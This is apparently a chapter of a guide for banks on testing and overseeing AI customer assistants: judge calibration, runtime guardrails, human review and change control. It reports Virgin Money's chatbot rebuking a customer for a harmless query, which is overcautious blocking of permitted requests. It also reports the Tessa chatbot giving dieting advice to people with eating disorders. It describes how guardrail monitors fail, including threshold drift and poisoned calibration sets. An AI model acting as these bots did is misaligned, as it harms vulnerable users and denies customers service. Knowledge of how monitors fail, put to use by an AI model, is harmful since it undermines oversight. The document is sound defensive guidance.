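Nobody can read 300,000 conversations, so banks often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether each one followed the rules. The same kind of judge can check live answers (see "Check answers while the assistant is running"). In CXBench, 466 runs had the right outcome but the wrong process. The judge alone failed 329 of them, so the headline result depends largely on the judge's accuracy.

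A judge that repeats its verdicts can look more dependable than it is. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a January study from the software company Workday, tested judges on two invented human-resources tools, one that drafted performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four models produced 320 texts from 80 made-up employee profiles. Each of the four then judged every text 90 times at a temperature of zero, for 115,200 judgments in all. They answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and gave a reason for each answer.

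The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often changed. Shergadwala extracted the key number, quotation or claim from each reason, grouped matching ones and measured the share in the largest group. This share was only 19% for the word limit in performance reviews. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times. The share was 35% for whether a career statement felt "action-oriented", and 96% when the judge had to point to specific project examples in the text.

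The low figure for word counts is convincing, because a text can't have both 185 and 192 words. The figures for tone are harder to interpret, because the grouping was strict and two different phrases from the same statement can both be good evidence that it is action-oriented. The study also didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and the models it used as judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are now old.

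Shergadwala also left out conditional rules, such as "if the customer is eligible, do X", which matter more for a bank. A judge that sees only the reply can't distinguish a step that was wrongly skipped from one that didn't apply. Most of the card rules are conditional, so the bank has to give the judge the card type and other tool results along with the reply. As Shergadwala advises, the bank should use code to check anything code can verify, including dates, word counts and the order of tool calls. It should file a judge's written reason as evidence only after someone has checked it.

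### Calibrate the judge against people

To find out how far to trust a judge, the bank has people label a sample of conversations without seeing its verdicts, then compares the two. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two measures. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad ones that it fails. If the judge passes a share $\hat{p}$ of the test conversations, the corrected estimate of the share that are really good is

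$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

CXBench provides realistic values. An expert reviewed 120 conversations and found 27 compliant and 93 not. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23 of the 27 and failed 83 of the 93, so $q_1$ is 85% and $q_0$ is 89%. These figures may overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers had used the same conversations to refine it.

Suppose a judge this accurate passes 80% of a bank's 3,000 test conversations. The corrected estimate is that 93% are good, but the method's 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 100%, mainly because the sensitivity estimate rests on only 27 good conversations. Running more tests would hardly narrow the interval. If people labelled 300 good and 100 bad conversations and the judge's accuracy stayed the same, it would shrink to about 88–99%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each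 kind as a pilot, then more of whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty.

A judge may also be more accurate on one assistant's replies than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using the same calibration for different models without justification. A bank comparing two suppliers should label conversations from both, especially if their scores are close.

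The correction doesn't work for rare failures. A judge that wrongly fails 15% of good conversations would raise about 450 false alarms in 3,000 tests, hiding the one or two real failures the bank is looking for. People should read every conversation the judge flags, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches a share $s$ of failures and people confirm no failures in $n$ tests, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about $3/(sn)$. For 3,000 tests, this is 0.11% if the judge catches 89% of failures and 0.2% if it catches half.

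The bank can estimate $s$ for a particular mistake by introducing it into correct replies. For example, it could delete "as soon as you notice the payment" from 200 correct replies about the deadline and count how many the judge flags.

People's ratings also have limits. Zhou and colleagues found that participants saw success in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in a third of those it marked as successes. A customer can be happy with a reply that breaks the policy, so the people who calibrate a judge need the rule cards and the account data as well as the chat.

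### Are human staff held to the same standard?

A bank's product team might object, with some justification, that nobody runs 300,000 test conversations on a new employee. Employees also quote wrong deadlines and forget to open disputes, and if the assistant makes these mistakes less often, delaying its release leaves customers with worse service. A bank that requires its assistant to fail no more than once in 100,000 conversations should therefore know how often its employees fail.

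Published results offer little help in comparing assistants with bank staff. The τ-Banking and CXBench scores only compare models with one another. Reviewers worked through each τ-Banking task by hand, which shows that a person can solve it with the right documents, but not how often a busy employee would. The nearest recent comparison covers office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. That standard applies to research staff and isn't a measured human error rate, so the result doesn't show whether an assistant answers card questions better than a call centre.

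A bank can collect the missing data itself, since it already records staff chats. Reviewers could score random samples of staff and assistant conversations using the same rule cards, without knowing which is which. If staff fail in 2% of conversations and the assistant in 1%, the bank would need about 2,300 conversations from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two samples must contain similar cases, because staff often receive the conversations that the assistant couldn't handle, which would make staff look worse.

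Using the human error rate as the benchmark can also make the release test much smaller. If reviewers find ten failures in 500 staff chats, the estimated staff failure rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 3.6%. To show that the assistant fails less often than the low end of that range, the bank needs about 270 tests with no failures, rather than 300,000.

Matching the average staff error rate is not enough, though, because an assistant's errors can reach more customers. An employee who misremembers the deadline misinforms only the customers they serve, and a colleague may notice. An assistant that combines the wrong two passages can give the same false deadline to everyone who asks in a similar way until someone finds the fault. The bank could reasonably accept the staff error rate for minor slips and still require thousands of tests without a missed fraud report, because one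 repeated fault there could cost many customers their refunds.

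## Check answers while the assistant is running

Even an assistant that passes its release tests will send some wrong replies, so firms add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block a reply, change it or pass it to a person before the customer sees it. A guardrail may be a word filter, a trained classifier, a comparison with the retrieved documents, a proof in formal logic or a member of staff. The disputed reply about the £42 payment, "You have 13 months from the date of your statement", is a good test for these checks because it is polite, on topic and nearly right.

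### Word and pattern filters

A filter is ordinary code that looks for listed words or patterns, such as an insult or a 16-digit card number. Staff can read and test it like a script, but an answer that passes has been checked only for what the code looks for. A filter that requires "13 months" in every answer about the deadline would pass the disputed reply. A better filter would calculate the deadline, 12 December 2027, from the debit date and reject any answer about the deadline that doesn't give that date. It would still have to recognise which answers are about the deadline, and it might miss one that says "you've got until the new year".

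Filters can also stop harmless messages. In January 2025 David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked Virgin Money's chatbot whether he could merge two of the bank's ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The bot told him not to "use words like that" and warned that it might end the chat, according to *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’* (Hogg, 2025) in Fortune. It had apparently treated the bank's own name as an insult. Virgin Money apologised, removed the bot and confirmed that he could merge the accounts.

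The bot was not generative. A person familiar with the matter told Fortune that it was an older model using basic natural language processing, not Redi, the bank's newer assistant. The bank said that more was involved than an exception for a single word, so the fault may have been in a keyword list, a trained classifier or both. According to Microsoft, Virgin Money had been using a Microsoft tool to add separate chatbots to its app and websites since January 2022. Microsoft (2025) reports that Redi has since combined several assistants, but neither account identifies the bot that rebuked Birch. The rebuke was probably prewritten, in which case the bot used approved wording and still gave the customer a useless answer.

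### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on examples of forbidden text, such as abuse or fraud, can recognise an insult that contains no word on a blocklist. But it only checks whether text resembles those examples, and the disputed reply looks like thousands of correct ones.

Small classifiers are fast enough for live chat. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average delay of 22 milliseconds for its own classifier, which missed 6 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless texts. Two other methods in the same test wrongly flagged 6% and 36% of the harmless texts. These figures come from the classifier's developers, and with only 238 harmless texts in the test, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 2%.

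Guardrail products differ widely in how well they detect violations of financial rules. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails on invented messages about financial misuse such as insider trading and money laundering. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B caught 86% of the violations, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail caught 53%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none. Microsoft's product mainly screens for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, which probably explains its score. Meta's LlamaGuard 2 caught 83%, but judging by its published scores, only about 53% of its alarms were right. About half the messages were violations, so it did little better than flagging at random. Two of the researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI security company. Most of these products have newer versions.

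Some newer guardrails read the firm's written policy along with each message, so the firm can change a rule without retraining them. *LPG* (2026) found that reordering the rules changed the accuracy of the faster guardrails by up to 7.4 percentage points. Guardrails that reasoned step by step were more accurate but took over ten times as long.

### Checks against the retrieved documents

A support check compares each claim in a reply with the passages in the prompt. A pass suggests that the passages support the reply, but they may still be incorrect or not apply to this customer. The disputed reply mixed two passages, so the checker has to detect that neither supports the whole sentence. If the search had returned only the wrong page, even a perfect support check would have passed the wrong deadline.

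Simple comparisons of wording miss invented facts that the model has paraphrased, as Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, point out, and methods that generate several answers and compare them take extra computation. A common alternative is a judge, the kind of model that "Test the assistant before release" used for scoring. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured a judge built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained for the task:

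| Test set | Source of the errors | Judge: errors caught | Judge: alarms that were right | Trained model: errors caught | Trained model: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model told to write wrong answers | 87% | 78% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| RAGTruth | Models' own mistakes | 86% | 48% | 70% | 64% |
| TRIVIA+ | Models' own mistakes | 82% | 60% | 77% | 58% |

The trained model was almost perfect at detecting planted errors but much worse at detecting natural ones, so a bank should distrust a supplier's detection rate unless the test used mistakes that an assistant really made. The judge also did worse when the reference text was longer than 5,000 characters, which is a reason to give it only the relevant paragraphs instead of whole policies.

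Most of the researchers work for Amazon, but the judge's model comes from Anthropic. They built TRIVIA+ from questions a model was likely to get wrong, and newer judges may do better. Still, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports similar figures for a different checker. That checker caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of its alarms were correct.

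### How many alarms are right

About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ contained an error. A bank's assistant should be wrong far less often, and the rarer the errors, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Suppose the assistant sends 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are wrong. A checker catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest, which is also the rate at which the tool-call gate described earlier stopped harmless calls. It stops 900 wrong replies, misses 100 and raises 1,188 false alarms, so only 43% of its 2,088 alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of replies is wrong and the checker flags a share $s$ of the wrong replies and $f$ of the correct ones, the share of alarms that are right is

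$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

This checker is well worth having because it cuts the error rate among the replies that customers receive from 1% to about 0.1%. At two minutes per alarm, staff need about 70 hours to review the alarms. But if the bank improves the assistant until only 100 replies in 100,000 are wrong, the same checker catches 90 of them and still raises about 1,200 false alarms. Only 7% of its alarms are then correct, and staff who have to dismiss 13 out of 14 may start to dismiss them all.

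Measured false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1.2%. The published scores for the judge on TRIVIA+ imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the correct answers. At that rate, it would stop about 28,600 correct replies along with 821 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Ordinary banking questions are probably easier to judge than those in TRIVIA+, but a bank should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before letting a judge block replies.

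A second checker helps only if it misses different errors from the first. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same errors. A date check in code and a judge are likely to miss different errors, while two judges built on similar models may miss the same ones.

### Translate the rule into logic

Checks based on formal logic are meant to give more than a probability that an answer is correct. The best-known product of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works, and the UK card rule is short enough to follow through each step.

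First, a language model turns the policy document into variables and rules. Regulation 74 needs four variables:

- $m$: the number of months from the debit to the customer's report
- $u$: true if the customer delayed unduly after noticing the payment
- $b$: true if the bank provided the required information about the payment
- $r$: true if the claim survives the time limits

The rule is then

$$r \iff \neg b \,\lor\, (\neg u \land m \le 13)$$

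In words, the customer can still claim if the bank failed to provide the information, or if the customer reported without undue delay and within 13 months. An expert at the bank reads this rule, corrects it and tries it on test cases before release. AWS's tool can show the rules in structured English and generate some of the test cases.

Suppose a customer then writes, "The payment left my account 12 months ago and I'm only reporting it now. Am I too late?" and the assistant drafts the reply, "No, you're still in time." Several language models independently translate this exchange into the premise $m = 12$ and the claim that $r$ is true.

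The last step uses a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. The solver combines the rules with the premise and looks for a case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false:

| Is there a case where the claim is true? | Is there a case where it is false? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid |
| No | Yes | Invalid |
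| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable: the answer depends on something nobody has stated |
| No | No | Impossible: the premise contradicts the rules |

Here the checker finds that the claim is true if the customer reported the payment as soon as she noticed it, but false if she delayed and the bank had given her the information. The verdict is "satisfiable", and the two cases reveal which condition the assistant left out. The assistant can then write, "If you told us as soon as you noticed the payment, you're in time." With $u$ false and $m = 12$, no case makes the claim false, so the new reply is valid.

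The check has therefore caught the omission that would make a lawyer strike out "You have 13 months". It also returns the rules that made the answer valid or invalid, which the bank can log with the policy version. The bank can then trace the verdict to its cause, although it still can't do this for the model's choice of words.

### The weak link is the translation

The solver's proof covers only the formulas it receives. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the language models that translate text into these formulas may make errors. If a result is wrong but the customer's rules are correct, it advises checking the translation first.

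The disputed reply shows how this could happen. The policy has a variable for the months since the debit but none for the statement date, so a translator might translate "13 months from the date of your statement" as $m \le 13$. If the customer has said he only just noticed the payment, $u$ is false, and the solver correctly proves that the translated reply is valid. The customer then relies on the real reply and reports the payment 22 days late.

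AWS tries to catch such errors by comparing different models' translations. By default, three models have to agree, or the tool reports that the text is ambiguous. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but if all three misinterpret a vague variable description in the same way, the tool assigns full confidence to the wrong translation.

Vague legal terms are harder still. Regulation 74 doesn't define undue delay, so a customer who spent two months in hospital may or may not have delayed unduly. The translator, a language model, has to set $u$ to true or false. That settles the legal question, because the solver takes the value as given. The US extension for extenuating circumstances has the same difficulty. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that the official commentary gives hospitalisation and extended travel as examples. A bank can write both into the description of a variable,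 but someone still has to decide whether the extension covers a customer who was nursing a dying parent.

The translator may also leave out parts of the draft. If the draft adds "and we'll refund you by Friday" and the policy has no variable for refund dates, a "valid" verdict doesn't cover that promise. The tool lists such fragments separately, and the bank's software should treat them as unchecked. *ATA* (2025) identifies another risk, that a translator produces a formula that is true whatever the facts, such as "you are in time or you are not". AWS's tool attaches a warning to such formulas.

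*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 translations by language models with reference versions. In 260 of them (27%), the solver gave the same verdict for both versions although they meant different things. For example, reversing "greater than" to "less than" may not change the verdict, because a solver can often satisfy either condition. The set left out translations that failed to run, so 27% is not an overall error rate. The paper also describes a model trained to spot the bad translations, which ranked a good one above a bad one about 96% of the time. Such a model is useful, but a guarantee that depends on it is again statistical.

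### What the logic check catches and what it costs

In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), an interview on Amazon's technology blog All Things Distributed, the Amazon scientist Byron Cook says that the product can verify accuracy "by up to 99%". The comparable figure from An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, is 99.4%, but it is a narrower measure. It counts only wrong approvals as errors, of which there were ten in 1,689 decisions, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%.

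Their other results show how much the tool holds back:

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong or incomplete answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| AWS logic check, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| AWS logic check, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| Three judge models must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| One judge model with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several generated answers | 86.3% | 21.1% |

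If 1,000 of 100,000 replies were wrong, the strictest logic check would, at these rates, approve about 14,800 replies, about 18 of them wrong. That error rate of 0.12% is close to the checker's in the earlier example, but the other 85,000 or so replies would have to be rewritten or passed to a person. Rewriting can get some of them approved. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers approved rose from 9% to 46% after an assistant revised them three times using the tool's feedback.

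Having an expert correct the rules also helps. After several hours of corrections to the rules for an airline's refund policy, the tool approved 45% of correct answers, up from 25%, and none of the 18 wrong ones. That sample is so small that the tool could still approve about 15% of wrong answers. In their main test, An and colleagues also created the wrong answers mechanically, by removing or negating conditions, and they acknowledge that real mistakes may look different. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that real mistakes would be harder to catch.

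Some of this caution is unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some policies that no algorithm can fully decide, a guard that never passes a forbidden reply must also block infinitely many permitted ones. "Never mislead the customer" may well be such a policy, but the rule on the 13-month date is not, since code can decide it exactly.

The AWS check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and needs the complete reply, so the assistant can't display words as it generates them. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the tool supports only US English and doesn't block anything itself, so the bank's code has to act on each result. For the card deadline, a bank that knows the debit date would do better to have code insert the date, as in the designs that limit the model's choices. A logic check makes more sense where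 many conditions interact and customers describe the facts in their own words, as with travel insurance claims.

### Have a person approve each reply

Healthcare has the most experience with human approval. In the usual design, a patient sends a message through a clinic's website, a language model drafts a reply in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician edits it, discards it or sends it. Patients can wait a few hours for such a reply, which would be too long for a customer in a live chat.

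*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In tests, reviewers often rated the drafts at least as clear and informative as clinicians' own replies. In real use, clinicians adopted few of them and almost always had to edit those they used. The drafts were also longer than clinicians' own messages. Many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen, but measured time savings were inconsistent, so it is hard to justify human approval by speed alone.

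There is less evidence on missed errors. Some errors are hard to see in the draft itself. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation with messages about patients aged 12 to 17, in which GPT-4 detected only 76% of the messages written by a parent or other proxy. The drafts disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, but a clinician who reads a draft without checking who sent the message could tell a parent something the teenager had said in confidence.

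People make mistakes even when checking is their only job. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators to judge whether a source supported each sentence of an answer. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The texts were long and difficult, but unlike clinicians, the annotators had no patients waiting. A clinician who has approved 99 good drafts in a row also has less reason to read the next one closely.

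A clinic can measure how often its clinicians miss errors by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue and counting how many they approve. Software should block these drafts from reaching patients. The clinic should also log the time between opening a draft and sending it. Someone who approves 150 words in four seconds hasn't read them, so in a dispute the approval is poor evidence that the draft was checked.

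### How much approved wording comes back

When a person approves each reply before it is sent, its wording has been reviewed as a script's would be, but only as thoroughly as the reviewer pays attention. Automated guardrails check only particular features of a reply, so a reply can pass them without anyone having approved its wording. Code can guarantee that the date is correct and that no sentence contains a full card number. A classifier or judge model makes some kinds of bad sentence rarer, and a logic check can prove that a reply follows from the policy if the translation into logic is correct.

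When the bank blocks a reply, it can still guarantee approved wording by having code send an approved template instead. If the blocked reply was in fact acceptable, the customer gets a slightly stiff answer rather than a refusal, so the bank can set a stricter threshold on topics for which it has a good template.

### Audit the guardrail too

A classifier or judge is a learned policy too, so it lacks some of the same properties that the assistant lacks. It can also stop working properly when the bank changes something else. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input instead of its text. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe.

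The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In one it fell by at least half, which makes a guardrail more permissive than its owner intended. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. At those rates, a bank with 40,000 harmless messages a day would go from about 400 false alarms a day to about 6,000. The update had moved the scores relative to the fixed threshold, but harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. A standard accuracy check tests for that ranking, so it would have missed the problem.

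The repair takes little work. The bank keeps a set of harmless messages, scores them again after each update and resets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. But it has to protect that set from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of such a set with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Rathmayr and colleagues use a separate, unchanging model to read the finished reply, so the check doesn't depend on the assistant's model. This also works when a supplier hosts the assistant and hides its internals. The replies may still change after an update, so the bank should measure missed errors and false alarms again. It should do the same whenever it edits a judge's prompt or reorders the rules in a policy-reading guardrail. It should also log the guardrail's version and threshold with every verdict.

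## Control changes to the assistant

Test results apply only to the version that the bank tested. In 2022 a supplier added generative AI to Tessa, a scripted health chatbot, and the charity that offered the chatbot says nobody told it about the change. Tessa later gave dieting advice on a website for people with eating disorders.

### How Tessa changed

Researchers at several US universities designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and a company now called Cass ran the software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the bot could only give answers from a decision tree that the researchers had written about body image, weight and food.

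Later that year, Cass added what it called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The bot's suggestions included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it told her that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Doctors consider such advice generally safe for people who need to lose weight, but not for someone with anorexia. NEDA took the bot down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

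NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that the change was part of NEDA's contract. The news reports don't quote the contract, but both statements could be true, because a contract can let a supplier upgrade its software without asking. NEDA paid nothing for the service, which may have left it little room to negotiate. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, a NEDA vice president had told a reporter before the shutdown that the bot "can't go off script", which was true of the version NEDA had agreed to offer.

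Rauws said that the Cass feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers, such as a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. Neither safeguard tests whether advice suits the people who will read it.

An earlier complaint shows that scripts need change control too. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organisation reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks such as crisps with fruit. Rauws said the advice came from the bot's prewritten text. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, said her team had not written it. A version history naming the author and approver of each sentence would have settled the disagreement.

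### What 25 messages in 25,000 leaves unknown

Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the holiday weekend before the shutdown, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson gave the same result as a percentage, saying "off messaging" happened 0.1% of the time.

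The percentage depends heavily on which messages are counted in the 25,000. If users typed half of them, the rate among Tessa's replies was 0.2%. Most replies probably had nothing to do with dieting. If only 250 answered questions about food or weight, one in ten of those was harmful, but neither organisation published how many did. The count also doesn't show whether the advice reached as many as 25 people or only a handful who had long conversations like Maxwell's, which lasted 35 minutes.

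Cass did the counting itself, and the reports don't give its criteria. The count covers one weekend, although the feature had been live since the previous year. Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% and that some of it came from people trying to trick the bot, so ordinary users may have seen such advice less often. But any visitor might have asked Maxwell's opening question. A 600% rise means seven times the usual traffic, so a normal weekend would have had about 3,600 messages. At the same rate, three or four of them would have been harmful and could easily have gone unnoticed.

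Thompson also said the charity had seen nothing like this among 5,289 users. That is weak evidence of safety, because someone at risk of an eating disorder may welcome dieting tips instead of reporting them. Rauws said NEDA had in fact reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature earlier in 2023. Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant.

### Why the trial no longer applied

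Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the original bot or join a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further in the chatbot group, a small effect. That group's odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The bot made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women had accepted thinness as an ideal. The trial compared the bot only with a waiting list, so it can't show whether the bot worked better than a simpler alternative such as a leaflet.

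The trial measured the effect of a fixed set of conversations. No woman in it could have received a generated reply about calorie deficits, so it did not measure how often such replies occur or how they affect readers. The new feature could have harmed some users while the scripted sessions continued to help others.

The upgrade also bypassed months of checking. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with the bot's replies. In one exchange, the bot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the bot sent its prewritten praise for the user's hard work. The team replaced the praise with neutral thanks. By March 2020 the team was finding only minor errors, but it had not checked the sentences that a model would write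 two years later.

Scripted bots are still in use in this field. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based bot that organisations in both countries have offered to the public.

### What a reviewer can see before a change

When the team replaced the praise, anyone could compare the old and new sentences and see which users would receive the new one. Script changes can still have side effects. In January 2020, a new reminder broke the unsubscribe command, and one user tried for another 18 lines to stop the messages. But a tester can rerun every path after each edit.

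A one-line change to a generative assistant can be as easy to read as a change to a script, but its effects can be much harder to predict. Suppose customers complain that the card assistant is long-winded, and someone adds "Keep replies under 20 words" to its standing instructions. The answer about the deadline, written in the approved style, has 23 words. To fit the limit, the model might drop "as soon as you notice the payment" and keep the 13 months. The new instruction doesn't mention deadlines, so a reviewer who reads only the edit would probably approve it.

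| What changes | What a reviewer can read beforehand | Answers it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted reply** | The old and new sentences | Those on that branch | That branch, and shared commands such as "stop" |
| **Document in the store** | The changed paragraphs | Any answer whose search results change | Questions on that topic, and a sample of others |
| **Standing instructions** | The changed lines | All | The full test set |
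| **Guardrail** | The changed rule, or only a version number if a supplier trained it | Any reply it checks | Known errors and harmless replies |
| **Model** | A version number and the supplier's release notes | All | The full test set and the guardrails |

### List the parts and fix their versions

A bank needs an inventory of the assistant's parts because it can't control changes to parts it doesn't know about. The inventory should cover the model and its settings, the standing instructions, the documents, the search program, the guardrails, the tools and any features that the supplier shares among its clients. Tessa's crisis module, for example, came from the supplier's general platform. When one user wrote that negative conversations were "only hurting myself", the module asked whether she had thought about taking her life, and the conversation went into a loop.

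Each part of the assistant needs a version number and an owner, and the bank should approve the combination as a numbered release. Software can then compare the live configuration with the approved one every day. If the supplier has to disclose its configuration, a newly enabled generative feature would show up as a mismatch.

Model suppliers commonly offer a general name that always points to the newest version of a model, and a dated name that points to one particular version. A bank should use the dated name. The assistant's behavior may still change, because the supplier can change its serving software or filters.

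A nightly test can detect some of these hidden changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the consultancy proposed one to the FDA in 2024 to catch cloud providers that change a model without notice. Suppose a bank sends its assistant the same 200 questions every night and usually finds about four wrong answers. Chance alone would produce 14 or more on fewer than one night in 10,000, so it is a very unlikely explanation if the bank finds that many. A single changed answer does not prove that the assistant has changed, because replies vary even when it hasn't.

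Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI withdrew the main model used in the Woebot trial from its own service in January 2024, about three months after the trial recruited participants. Firms using it through that service had to switch to a model the trial had not tested.

Notice periods can be too short for a bank to replace a model comfortably. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If a chatbot supplier needs 30 of those days to adapt its product, the bank has 30 left to test the new model, correct its instructions and release it gradually. These terms change, so a bank should record the retirement date of each model it uses and start preparing the replacement well before the formal notice arrives.

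### Run the same tests again

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. The bank keeps a standing set of cases, which should include every serious failure it has found, and runs the old and new releases on it side by side.

Comparing only total failures can hide a problem. Suppose the old and new releases each fail 60 of 3,000 cases. If the new one fails 40 that the old one passed, and eight of those are missed fraud reports, the bank should reject it despite the identical score. People should read every case that went from pass to fail. The bank should also run those cases several times on both releases, because some will have changed by chance.

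To judge whether the overall balance has shifted, the bank can ignore the cases on which both releases agree. Suppose that 20 cases differ, of which 15 got worse and 5 got better. If the change made no difference on average, each case would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of 15 or more getting worse would be

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.02$$

The new release is therefore probably worse. This calculation weights all failures equally, so the bank still needs separate limits for fraud reports and other high-risk cases.

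The standing set doesn't replace the fresh, hidden cases described in "Test the assistant before release". When the model changes, the bank also has to re-test the guardrails and reset their thresholds if necessary.

Small changes can add up. If the bank lets each release be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, ten releases could raise the failure rate from 1% to 3% without breaking the rule. According to *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants in a February 2026 workshop run by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, strongly agreed that cumulative change needs explicit attention but were unsure when a series of updates amounts to a new product. A bank can avoid some of this cumulative decline by comparing each release with the last one that went through full approval, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

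### Release it to a few customers first

Real customers will ask things that the tests left out, so the bank should limit how many of them use a new release at first. With 40,000 conversations a day, it could send 1% of them, or 400, to the new release. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the bank would expect about three such conversations in a week, compared with 280 if it had switched everyone. There is a 94% chance of at least one that week, but the bank learns from it only if someone recognises the mistake. Reviewers should therefore read all the trial conversations on high-risk topics instead of waiting for complaints.

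The software should assign each customer at random to one of the two releases and keep them on it throughout a conversation. The bank can then compare the two groups over the same days, when both face the same news, outages and fraud campaigns.

An organization also needs to be able to return to the previous release, so it should keep that whole release ready to run, including its instructions, documents and guardrails. A bank that waits until the old model's retirement date to switch can't return to it, so it should switch while both models are available. Returning to the old release doesn't undo actions the new one has already taken. If the new release opened 30 unwanted disputes, staff still have to close them.

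When no earlier release is safe, the assistant can fall back on approved templates for common requests. NEDA had no such fallback and took Tessa offline until it and the researchers could revalidate all the content.

Quick repairs need the same care as other changes. Rauws said Cass could fix flaws in less than an hour when users pointed them out. This speed limits the harm from the original fault but leaves little time to check what else the repair changed. A bank can block the faulty answer at once with a template, then test the permanent repair like any other release.

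### Put the controls in the contract

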